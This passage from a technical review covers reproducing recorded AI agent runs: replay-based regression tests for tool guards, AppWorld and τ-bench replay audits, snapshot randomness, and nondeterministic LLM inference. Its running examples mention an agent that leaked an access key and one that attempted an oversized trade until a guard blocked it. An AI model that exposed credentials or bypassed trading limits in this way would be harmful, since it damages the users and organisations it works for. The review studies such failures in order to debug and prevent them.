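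The test serves the first model answer from the record, including the bad request. The tool then runs live with its current code, followed by the second model step. An automatic check passes only if the guard blocked the action. For all six failures, the test failed the original tool, passed the guarded one, and passed a version with harmless edits. A second method, which served every step from the record, failed all three versions each time. It never ran the tool, so it returned the recorded failure regardless of the new code.

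Chawla and Koul next broke the guards on purpose. They used a program to make 192 altered versions of the guarded tools, known as mutants, each with one small change, such as "greater than" replaced with "greater than or equal to". A test catches a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the intact guard. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants, and the method that served everything from the record caught none.

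The tests missed 141 mutants. In 110 of these, the change made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught it. The other 31 altered details that the check deliberately ignores, such as a status label, while the guard still blocked the action. The tests caught 62% of the 82 mutants that behaved differently on the recorded input, and they missed none that let the recorded unsafe action through.

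The 110 do reveal a limit. Suppose a mistake in the trading guard raised the cap to $150,000. The guard would still block the recorded $190,000 order, and the test would pass, but an order for $140,000 would go through. TxDesk, a commenter on Tisha's post, made the related point that a repair tested on one recorded incident has a sample size of one, and suggested also running the test on slightly changed versions of the recorded prompt and tool results.

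The cut-point test was also bound to beat the other method, which never runs the repaired code and so could only score zero out of 192. A more natural comparison would be with an ordinary unit test that gives the guarded tool an order for 1,000 shares, but the study did not include one. Such a test would probably catch most of the same mutants. Unlike the unit test, a cut-point test takes the bad request from a real recording, so no one has to imagine it. It also runs the later steps, so the developer sees what the agent does after the refusal.

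Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, the guards and the checks together, so they caution that the results do not measure how well the method finds faults in general. The six agents have no loops or retries. Chronicle also cannot yet reproduce an error that a recorded step raised, which rules out a common kind of agent failure, in which a tool times out and the agent handles it badly.

### The case for regression tests

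Developers mostly want these tools for regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to catch old faults that return. Tisha gives three reasons for keeping live models out of such tests. First, calls cost money, and 50 developers each proposing ten changes, with 20 tests per change, would trigger 10,000 test runs. Second, answers vary, so a test that expects exact wording fails at random. Third, each call takes two to ten seconds, so 30 calls take one to five minutes. Chronicle ran all six of its recorded failures in under four milliseconds.

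Recording also adds little time. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds per call. They also timed 50 calls to a small real model with recording on and 50 with it off, and the difference was too small to separate from the model's own variation. Docker suggests another use for recording, where a customer records a failing session and sends the file to the support team.

A team that has added a guard against oversized trades wants to know that the guard still works after later code changes. Replaying a fixed bad request without running the model tests this better than using a live model, which might not repeat its mistake.

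The argument fails when the fix is a new instruction to the model, a problem Tisha calls the trap in the fix cycle. The new instruction changes the request, so the recorder finds no match and the developer must again call a live model, which may behave well by chance. It is worse if the recorder matches loosely enough to return the old answer, because the test then passes or fails on the model's answer to the old instruction. Docker's post recommends recording one session with an expensive model and then trying up to 100 agent configurations against it. This can reveal whether a configuration crashes, but not whether it improves the model's answers. The post does advise making a new recording after significant changes to the instructions.

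Recorded answers also hide changes on the provider's side. If a provider alters a model without renaming it, the recorded tests keep passing while the live agent fails. Tisha's solution is to run a few live tests every night and have a second model judge any output whose wording may legitimately change.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing a new model or prompt by giving it the recorded tool results and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion at each step and the same final verdict. A team could run 50 old investigations this way before an upgrade and count how many verdicts change. The method works only while the new model requests information that the old run collected.

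## Re-executing recorded actions in a restored environment

Action replay runs the tools again, so it can show whether the recorded calls still have their original effects. In the published audits, most do. The exceptions usually involve random numbers, and some of them don't affect the replay's printed output or anything it stores in a database.

### The AppWorld audit

Liu and Lu carried out the most detailed audit, using failed runs from AppWorld. In this benchmark, agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as a phone, an email service and a music player. The apps keep their data between requests, so an agent can look up anything it has forgotten (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*). The agent submits short pieces of Python code that call the apps' functions, and each submission is one interaction. An automatic checker then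 tests whether the run met the task's requirements.

The audit used 147 old runs by an agent based on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agent had succeeded in 76 and failed in 71, and Liu and Lu replayed every failure. Each replay ran the archived code unchanged in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without network access.

Liu and Lu replayed the failures under two settings, which differ in how they treat random numbers. A program's random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Under the declared settings, the replay set the seed to 123 once, at the start. Under the reset settings, it set the seed to 123 again before every interaction. Liu and Lu ran each failure twice under both settings, for a total of 284 replays.

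They compared three things with the record:

- *Printed output.* Everything the code printed had to match, apart from line endings and blank space at either end.
- *Database changes.* AppWorld saves the changes to its databases in 12 files, and all 12 had to match byte for byte.
- *Verdict.* The run had to fail again, with the same numbers of passed and failed tests. Liu and Lu did not compare which tests passed.

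A failure counted as matching only if both repetitions matched. The table gives the number of failures that matched, differed or remained unknown.

| Checks applied | Declared settings | Reset settings |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 matched, 29 differed | 68 matched, 2 differed, 1 unknown |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 matched, 4 differed, 1 unknown | 70 matched, 1 unknown |
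| Verdict only | 70 matched, 1 unknown | 70 matched, 1 unknown |

The unknown case is a long run that never finished. Liu and Lu gave each attempt ten minutes, and the run completed 84 to 91 of its 99 interactions. It is not listed as unknown in the top row, which covers the declared settings, because its printed output had already differed.

Resetting the generator raised the number of matches by 26 with all three checks, but by only four without the output check. Most of the replays that failed the strict test had therefore printed different output but left the same data behind.

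### Where the differences came from

Of the 29 failures that differed under the declared settings, 25 differed because of login tokens. When an AppWorld agent logs in to an app, it receives an access token, a signed string that it must send with later requests. The login code gives each token a random expiry time, so the printed text depends on how far the random number generator has advanced.

The number of login requests predicted almost perfectly whether a run matched under the declared settings. All 41 runs with at most one login request matched under both settings. Of the 30 runs with two or more, only one matched under the declared settings, but 27 matched under the reset settings. One explanation is that the original harness also reset its generator frequently. Liu and Lu do not claim this, because they could not fully identify the software that produced the old runs. They treat the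 reset as an experimental control applied to every case.

They also let the 25 replays with different token text continue to the end of the recorded code. In 24 of them, both the database changes and the verdict matched the record. The other was the run that never finished.

How the agent wrote its code partly determines whether a replay works when a value such as a token changes. The recorded code could work with new tokens if it stored each token in a variable and passed the variable to later requests. But if the model copied a token from the printed output into its next piece of code, the replay would send the old token, and the app might reject it.

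The two remaining text differences under the reset settings were in error messages. One was an extra line in the list of function calls that led to the error, and the other was a suggested correction for a misspelt name. Differences like these occur between Python versions. When Liu and Lu ignored them, every replay that finished under the reset settings matched on all three checks.

The last four of the 29 printed the right text but made different database changes. Liu and Lu also checked the final rows and found differences in the phone app's database, including in users, text messages and password-reset codes. AppWorld's checker tests only what the task requires, so the verdict stayed the same and all four would have passed an audit that compared only verdicts.

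The choice of check also affects which failures researchers can still study. Under the declared settings and all three checks, none of the 20 runs that used several apps matched, and only four of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions did. After the reset, the numbers rose to 18 and 21. Every run with several apps also had repeated logins, so the tokens may account for the whole pattern. Still, a researcher who kept only strict matches under the declared settings would have mostly short, single-app failures left.

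### State outside the three checks

One failed run passed every check when replayed under each of the two settings. It was a long run, with 65 interactions, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps. Its two replays are the ones mentioned earlier that had identical final rows but wrote different rows when given the same request afterward.

That request was to email a password-reset code to a particular address. Both replays reported success and printed the same response, but their rows differed because the code is random and their generators were at different positions. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same seed just before the request, the rows matched in both repetitions. The result matters to someone who needs the exact stored data, but less to someone who wants to know whether a password reset works, because both codes may be valid.

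The effect on the login tokens was more serious. Under the reset settings, the generator was at the same position for each login and the simulated clock did not move, so every login produced the same token. Under the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens. The run had printed only the first token, so the output check could not detect the repetition.

Liu and Lu then ran a short program in both replays. It logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first token to read data and create a playlist. They also ran versions in which they chose the latest token themselves.

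| Latest token | Declared settings | Reset settings |
|---|---|---|
| Left as the replay produced it | First token still works, playlist created | First token no longer works |
| Made equal to the first token | First token no longer works | First token no longer works |
| Made different from the first token | First token still works, playlist created | First token still works, playlist created |

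Logging out cancels a token by its value, so if the latest token equals the first, logging out with one cancels both. AppWorld keeps the cancelled tokens in the program's memory, so comparing databases does not reveal the difference. The two lower rows of the table confirm that identical tokens caused the difference, although a computer fault destroyed one of the two repetitions behind the bottom row.

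So two replays of one failure can pass the same strict test and then respond differently to the same program. A repair tested on both could succeed in one and fail in the other. Comparing the recorded requests as well would probably have distinguished this pair, because the tokens appear in the requests, but Liu and Lu did not do so.

They chose this case because it could explain the mechanism, so it cannot show how often such differences occur. Their wider results come from one old version of AppWorld, one harness and one model, and the 71 failures belong to only 32 families of related tasks. They did not measure whether including or excluding the disputed cases would change the ranking of any debugging method. The complete archive contains protected benchmark material that they cannot publish, which limits how far others can check the work.

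### Checkers that change the environment

Liu and Lu saved the database changes before running AppWorld's checker. If the checker runs in the same process as the replay, it can redirect AppWorld's database code to the data from the start of the task. A program that exports the changes afterwards may then read the wrong database. This mistake would have reduced the number of matching failures from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 under the reset settings.

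The replays were sound, and the data they produced were still intact. For all ten failures affected under the reset settings, Liu and Lu kept the original database objects and exported the changes from them. The exported files then matched the archive in both repetitions. Saving a copy before the checker runs, or running the checker in a separate process, also avoids the problem.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a checker problem with much larger consequences in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated user. Part of the verdict depends on whether the final database is correct. To determine what the database should contain, the checker resets it and executes a reference solution. The checker returns a correct verdict but leaves the database in the state that solution produced.

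Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended. By then it was comparing the reference solution with itself, so it recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. When Chen executed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, only 2,883 passed. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the user, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first.

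Chen does not claim that the benchmark's published scores are wrong, because its runner uses the verdict the checker returns and does not read the database again. Action replay works well for cases like this, where the only question is what the recorded actions did to a database. Chen rescored thousands of old runs without calling a model.

### Snapshots and random-number generators

Replaying every action from the start takes time, so many systems save a snapshot of the environment partway through a run and restore it later. A natural test is to restore several copies and check that they behave alike, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed how this test can fail.

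The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to fill hidden slots in a grid. The benchmark can make tool calls fail at random at a chosen rate. A fixed procedure that was given the right answers replaced the model and retried failed calls, so any difference between two continuations came from the environment.

With random failures turned off, five copies restored from snapshots agreed at each of 108 distinct states. The comparison also caught all 45 changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately made to the saved data. But it could only cover data in the snapshot, which did not include the random-stream position.

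They then turned the failures on and compared continuations from 24 states with the live run. Each state had its own seed. The table shows how many states had a continuation that differed.

| Continuation | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by executing the recorded steps again | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
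| Snapshot restored into a newly seeded process | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored together with its random-stream position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the third row, the five copies restored from each snapshot matched one another in all 24 states, so a test that compared only the copies would have given a perfect score at both failure rates.

For example, suppose a seed produces the numbers 0.71, 0.35, 0.90, 0.12, 0.64 and 0.48, and a tool call fails if its number is below 0.20. The run makes three calls, which use the first three numbers, before the system takes a snapshot. The run then makes three more calls.

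| Continuation | Numbers used | Result of the three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Live run | 0.12, 0.64, 0.48 | Fails, succeeds, succeeds |
| Restored copy A | 0.71, 0.35, 0.90 | Succeeds, succeeds, succeeds |
| Restored copy B | 0.71, 0.35, 0.90 | Succeeds, succeeds, succeeds |
| Restored copy with the saved position | 0.12, 0.64, 0.48 | Fails, succeeds, succeeds |

Copies A and B have the correct seed, but both start the random number sequence from the beginning, so they agree with each other despite being wrong. Adding more copies with the same mistake would not reveal the error. It shows up only when a copy is compared with a live or rebuilt run, as the replay certificate requires.

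Seeding the restored processes hid the problem. In an earlier version of the experiment without seeds, the five copies drew different random numbers and disagreed with one another in 17 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 of 24 at the higher. A developer who responded by setting a fixed seed would have removed the disagreement, but the copies would still have been wrong.

The failure rate affects how often the error becomes visible. If two processes use unrelated random numbers, a call's results differ when exactly one of the two fails. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Over seven calls, the chance of at least one difference is 1 − 0.905^7, or about 50%. At a 20% failure rate, it is about 93%. The real continuations varied in length, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp used those lengths to calculate expected rates of 45% and 84%. The observed rates were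 38% and 83%, so the restored snapshots reproduced the live run's tool failures about as well as unrelated random numbers would have.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the results with one seed per state as their main results after seeing them. Such a choice can exaggerate a finding, but here it made the finding look weaker. When they used the benchmark runner's single fixed seed for every state, the restored copies differed from the live run in 18 and 24 of the 24 states.

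The second row of the results table is encouraging for action replay. Re-executing the recorded steps from the original seed draws the same random numbers as the original run, so the generator reaches the right position without a saved copy of its state. This works only if the investigator knows the seed and nothing else draws from the generator. AgentCE-Bench's runner executes several tasks at once with a shared generator, so the numbers a task receives may depend on the order in which the tasks draw them.

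Restoring the position also differs from Liu and Lu's method of resetting the generator before every interaction. In the made-up sequence, resetting before every call would give each call 0.71, so no tool would ever fail. Resetting makes replays agree with one another, but it changes how the environment behaves unless the original run also reset the generator before every interaction.

Besides random numbers, a snapshot can miss data that a program holds in memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried saving and restoring AppWorld's database files. The program had kept its databases open in memory, so it ignored the restored files without reporting an error. After they cleared the open databases, all 25 restored copies, from five tasks, matched.

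Min and colleagues re-executed recorded code, rather than loading snapshots, to restore AppWorld runs at 590 points. They then compared how an agent continued from each point with different versions of its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the check on these restorations confirmed that the code was the same, but that nobody measured whether the resulting states were the same. The small AppWorld tests make a large error less likely, but they used different, shorter sequences of actions.

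### Files and shell commands

Runs are easier to replay in environments with few sources of randomness. Liu and Lu tested 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a model calls functions that act on simulated systems, such as a file system. A small Qwen model had failed in ten of the runs and succeeded in two. They replayed each run twice and found no difference in the functions' return values, the visible state or the verdict.

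Finding no discrepancy in these 12 runs does not show that BFCL is free of such problems. Liu and Lu chose the runs to cover seven kinds of tool, and about three-quarters of the calls went to the file system. Even if the runs had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a discrepancy rate of up to 22%.

They also deliberately built a faulty copy of the BFCL file system that contained all the files but no record of the current directory, the folder where commands take effect. The faulty copy passed the check on visible state. When they created a file in both copies, it appeared in the correct folder in the complete copy but at the top of the file system in the faulty one. This is the same kind of error as the missing random-stream position, although this environment has no randomness.

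Most coding agents work through shell commands. Under a strict standard for replaying their runs, applying the recorded edits to the project's starting version must produce the same files that the original run ended with, and every shell command must print exactly the same bytes as before. This standard is sensitive to timestamps, but nobody has to judge which differences matter. If a command's output differs, it depended on something outside the record, such as the clock, the network or an installed package.

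Some coding runs come close to this standard. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when guidance reaches a coding agent, replayed 240 runs, and 236 produced identical raw output. In the other four, the agent had tried to install a Python package without network access, and the wording of the retry messages differed. The order of actions, exit codes, Python source files and final state still matched.

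Shen and colleagues had less success with runs on real software faults, even though they masked values such as timestamps. Of the 24 runs they could not reconstruct, 22 first differed in printed output, one in a return code and one in the set of changed files. Python scripts caused seven of these first differences, test runs seven, file-writing commands five, and `git stash`, which sets unfinished changes aside, five.

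The outputs contained random tokens, generated names, or items in an unpredictable order. For example, `git stash` creates an identifier that depends partly on the current time. A Python script that prints a set of text strings can also list them in a different order each time it runs, unless the user fixes a setting called the hash seed.

Shen and colleagues allowed for reordering by also comparing outputs with their lines sorted and, as a last resort, by comparing their character counts. They report 28 exact matches, 32 matches with sorted lines and 10 by character count. The paper labels these as counts of steps, but they add up to the 70 accepted runs, so each run was probably counted under the loosest comparison it needed. Comparing character counts is a very weak test because it can't distinguish "12 failed" from "21 failed".

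In this study, long runs replayed best. Among the failed runs selected for the main study, 18 of the 20 that had reached the step limit could be reconstructed, compared with 29 of the other 44. Shen and colleagues suggest that runs that hit the limit rarely reach the commands that print unpredictable values. In AppWorld, long runs had matched least often under the declared settings, so a run's length seems to matter less than what it does.

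*Before the First Edit?* compared output more strictly and still reported the higher rate, 98% compared with 74%, probably because the tasks and the commands the agents ran were different.

Researchers who plan to replay many runs can remove unstable tasks beforehand. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that reran candidate tasks three times and kept only those with consistent results. The filter removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in another. In the first collection, most of the problems came from tests that relied on the order of a set, on Python's hash seed or on an unstated time zone.

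Three consistent results do not guarantee a stable test, because a test that fails 5% of the time will pass three times in a row 86% of the time. Filtering also makes the remaining tasks less representative, because projects whose tests fail at random are the sort where an agent may go wrong. An investigator who drops every run that does not replay exactly is likely to lose failures caused by unpredictable tools first.

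### What the recorded actions can establish

A successful action replay shows that carrying out the recorded actions from the restored starting state is enough to produce the effects the investigator compared. In the leaked access key example, that would be enough to locate the fault in the diagnostic script without knowing why the model chose the command. Action replay can also correct a wrong verdict, as in Chen's study, or show which actions in a long failed run were unnecessary for the failure.

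If the effect does not recur, the investigator learns less than if it had, because the restored environment may lack something the original had, or the effect may have depended on chance. Neither possibility means the record is false. Repeating the replay with different seeds can help tell these explanations apart, provided the seed controls the relevant source of chance.

Action replay cannot show how the model would have responded to a different output, because the next recorded action runs regardless of what the tools print. Suppose the failing test in the example depended on the order of a set, and it happens to pass when the replay reaches step 3. The replay will still run the diagnostic command, edit the configuration file and post the report. A live model that saw every test pass might have stopped there and not leaked the key.

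Liu and Lu apply this limit to their own results. The 24 AppWorld replays with different token text ended in the right state, but only because the code was fixed in advance. A new expiry time seems unlikely to change a model's plan, but only running the model can test that. Even then, a different action would not by itself show that the changed text caused it, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

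## Repeating the model calls: why the same input can give a different run

An investigator can check whether the model would choose the same actions again by sending it a recorded prompt and comparing the new answer with the old one. The answers often differ even when the requests are identical. The software that serves the model picks words partly at random, rounding differences can change which word it picks, and the company running the model may have changed something since the original run.

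### How the software picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. The serving software then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a token at random using these probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. A seed fixes the random numbers for the draws.

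Developers who want repeatable runs usually set the temperature to zero, fix a seed, or both. But these settings only control what happens after the model has computed its scores, and the scores can vary between runs. Suppose the software chooses the token `make` if its probability is above the random number, which the seed has fixed at 0.600. If the probability is 0.601 in the original run and 0.599 in the repeat, the same random number gives a different token.

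*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly across GPUs, batch sizes and models, while those near 0 or 1 varied negligibly. This is because, at a temperature of 1, a small change Δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)Δ, which is 0.25Δ when p is 0.5 and 0.01Δ when p is 0.99. A repeated run is therefore most likely to depart from the original where the model had two or more plausible ways to continue.

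### A rounding difference that changes the action

The scores vary because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows this with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

A made-up example shows how this can change what an agent does. Suppose the coding agent that leaked a key is about to write its command at step 4, and the leading candidates for the first token are `make` and `git`. The computer keeps three significant digits, and each score is the sum of four numbers:

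- `make`: 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −99
- `git`: 1.00, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05

| Order of addition | Score of `make` | Score of `git` | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number after another | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, adding 0.4 again gives 100, and 100 − 99 = 1.00 | 1.20 | `git` |
| In two pairs | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, 0.4 − 99 = −98.6, and 100 − 98.6 = 1.40 | 1.20 | `make` |

The exact score of `make` is 1.80, so both orders of addition give the wrong result, but only one changes which token the model picks. Real processors keep more digits when they add, so the differences are usually much smaller and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. However, a single changed token can change the rest of the run, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. An agent that starts its command with `git` may look through the project's history and never run the diagnostic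 script or see the key.

### Why the order changes between calls

In a post, Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same input can give different outputs because the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies. A more common explanation is that a GPU does many additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that this doesn't happen when a model generates text. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time.

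*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) that adds four numbers for each request. When there is only one request, the kernel splits the numbers between two processing units to keep both busy, so it adds them in two pairs. When there are four requests, both units already have enough work, so each unit takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers one after another. In the example above, the agent would therefore choose `make` on a quiet server and `git` on a busy one. The agent's log does not include how many other people were using the server.

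*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists other shortcuts that have the same effect, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks and reusing stored results for the part of a prompt that the server has already processed. Agents depend heavily on this reuse because every prompt repeats the history so far. During the original run, the server probably still had stored results from earlier steps. A replay a week later starts without them, so the server computes the same history in a different way.

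Many large models also use expert routing, in which a small component sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which may change the scores by much more than the rounding error itself. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert accepts at once, so other users' requests can affect the routing. But expert routing does not make a model unpredictable if the arithmetic is fixed. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 both use expert routing, and Zhao and colleagues got identical outputs from each.

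### Making the arithmetic repeat

According to Zhao and colleagues, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil et al., 2024) found that output varied for the same input in every hosted model tested, and that the best and worst possible scores on a task differed by as much as 70%. That figure seems to come from picking the best or worst answer to each question, so the scores of two actual runs would normally be much closer.

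Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. The lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and 1,000 identical answers with batch-invariant ones. According to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a personal blog post about the work, the answers from the ordinary kernels first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City, both of which are correct.

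Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes based on this idea. Qin and colleagues tested whether these modes produce exactly the same scores when the server processes the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, both of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations and one of SGLang's two deterministic configurations passed every test. The other SGLang configuration passed when the batch changed, but its scores matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the server reprocessed text it had generated token by token.

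None of the four configurations passed with Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly. FA3 and Triton are alternative versions of the attention kernels, which relate each token to the earlier ones.

| Serving software, running Gemma 3 4B | Different batch | Prompt split differently | Generated text read back | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
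| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

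Vosti is Qin and colleagues' own system, which always uses the same kernels with the same settings. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the result is supported by a machine-checked proof that assumes some components are correct. The test counts a difference in the last bit of any score as a failure, but most such differences leave the chosen token unchanged, so the failures in the table are less serious than they look. The prompts were also random strings of tokens instead of real agent histories. Still, a setting with "deterministic" in its name is not enough evidence that a run will repeat exactly, so the investigator has to test the model and configuration in question.

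Making the arithmetic repeatable also slows generation. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang's deterministic mode was 34% slower on average. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode increased the time to generate one token for each of 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut the server's total output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing this mode cut the output of its entire 11-request batch by 56%.

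Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun keeps the fast kernels but processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to a fixed size, which cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. It suits a busy server, since padding wastes most of the work when only one request is active. The direct test of its repeatability used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. In a simulated agent workload, Vosti finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

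These drawbacks are minor for an investigator who replays one run. A bigger problem is that the original run probably used the fast default mode. Switching to a deterministic mode afterwards makes the replays agree with one another, but their arithmetic differs from the original's, so they may all take a path that the original did not. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored snapshots had the same weakness. To avoid it, the developer would have to turn on deterministic mode before the incident.

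Even then, CoRun's guarantee requires the same model weights, sampling settings, hardware and software, the same division of the model across GPUs, and the same seed at the start of the request. Someone who runs their own model can record all of this and keep it fixed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated 34 calls on a server they controlled, and all 34 answers were identical.

### Hosted models

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried a model hosted by another company, at temperature 1 with a fixed seed. They repeated identical requests and compared four pairs of answers, none of which matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often answers match, since even if each pair had a 50% chance of matching, there would be no matches about 6% of the time. The responses also lacked the identifier that some providers return for their current set-up, so the provider may have ignored the seed.

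Users of a hosted model have little control over the conditions that make arithmetic repeatable. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists batching, unannounced model updates and replaced kernels as reasons identical requests to commercial services can give different answers. To limit the effect, its experiments ran the compared methods on the same day and used fixed model versions where the provider offered them. The study was also repeated with a model whose weights are public.

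An unchanged model name is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) called five hosted models 200 times each, and each service returned the same model name every time. The paper lists the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers did not disclose them. A provider could change those settings, or the kernels, without changing the name.

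Providers also withdraw old models, so the investigator may have to use a newer one. If the newer model doesn't reproduce the leak, that is weak evidence about the model that caused it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models. Only five were fit to repeat, and none of those fully reproduced. Missing code or data can also prevent a repeat, so these figures don't measure the effect of model changes alone.

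Temperature zero may not even be available for reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service rejects a temperature setting for these models, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. In the paper's test, DeepSeek's R1 received the same prompt twice with temperature set to zero and gave the same correct answer, but derived it differently each time.

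R1's derivations were visible, but many hosted models hide some or all of their reasoning, so the log lacks part of the text that led to the answer. When two answers differ, the investigator may not be able to find where the reasoning diverged. If the original model also received its earlier reasoning as input at later steps, a prompt rebuilt from the log differs from the original input.

The log can also contain the wrong settings. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the program running the experiments recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models but never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who repeated those runs at the logged temperature of zero would have tested a different configuration. Saving the exact request sent to the provider avoids this mistake.

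### From one call to a whole run

Even a small chance of a difference at each step can make a long run unlikely to repeat exactly. If each step repeats exactly with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps repeat with probability p^n.

| Chance that one step repeats | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

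If each step has a 95% chance of matching the original, more than half of repeat runs will have diverged by step 14. For a 50-step run to repeat in full 90% of the time, each step would have to match 99.8% of the time.

Real steps differ in reliability and are not independent, so when steps repeat 99% of the time on average, the chance that a whole 50-step run repeats can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if 49 steps always repeat and the other one, where two commands are nearly tied, repeats half the time. It is 99% if the steps change together, for example because the server behaves exactly as before in 99% of repeats and every step changes in the rest.

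The calculation also assumes that every step receives its original input. After the first difference, the prompt includes the model's new text, so later steps receive different input. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's reruns, 52 of 56 calls had no matching request in the original run, which left about one comparable call per rerun. To measure how reliably each step repeats, an investigator should send the model every recorded prompt separately instead of letting one rerun continue to the end. Sending each prompt several times also shows at which steps the model's top options were nearly tied.

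These figures are for identical text, which is usually stricter than an investigator needs. The model may introduce the same command with a different sentence, or read two files in the opposite order, without changing how the files end up. If the text repeats 95% of the time at each step but the action repeats 99.5% of the time, a 50-step run has an 8% chance of identical text and a 78% chance of identical actions, again assuming independence. Other small differences matter a great deal, such as one changed letter in a file name. Identical actions can also have different results, because tools may use their own random numbers.

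### The same decision by different paths

*Replayable Financial Agents* measured this difference between text and behaviour in 2,957 agent runs on synthetic financial tasks. In the compliance task, the agent investigates a transaction alert and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the data-repair task, it decides whether to fix a faulty record automatically, escalate it or quarantine it. Each task has 50 cases, and an agent has at most five turns per case.

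The local models ran each case eight times, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The hosted models ran each case three times. The table shows the percentage of cases in which every run produced the same decision, and the percentage in which every run called the same tools in the same order.

| Model | Runs per case | Compliance decision | Compliance tool sequence | Data-repair decision | Data-repair tool sequence |
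|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (local) | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Two results cover fewer cases, 44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 for Opus 4 on data repair. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current models.

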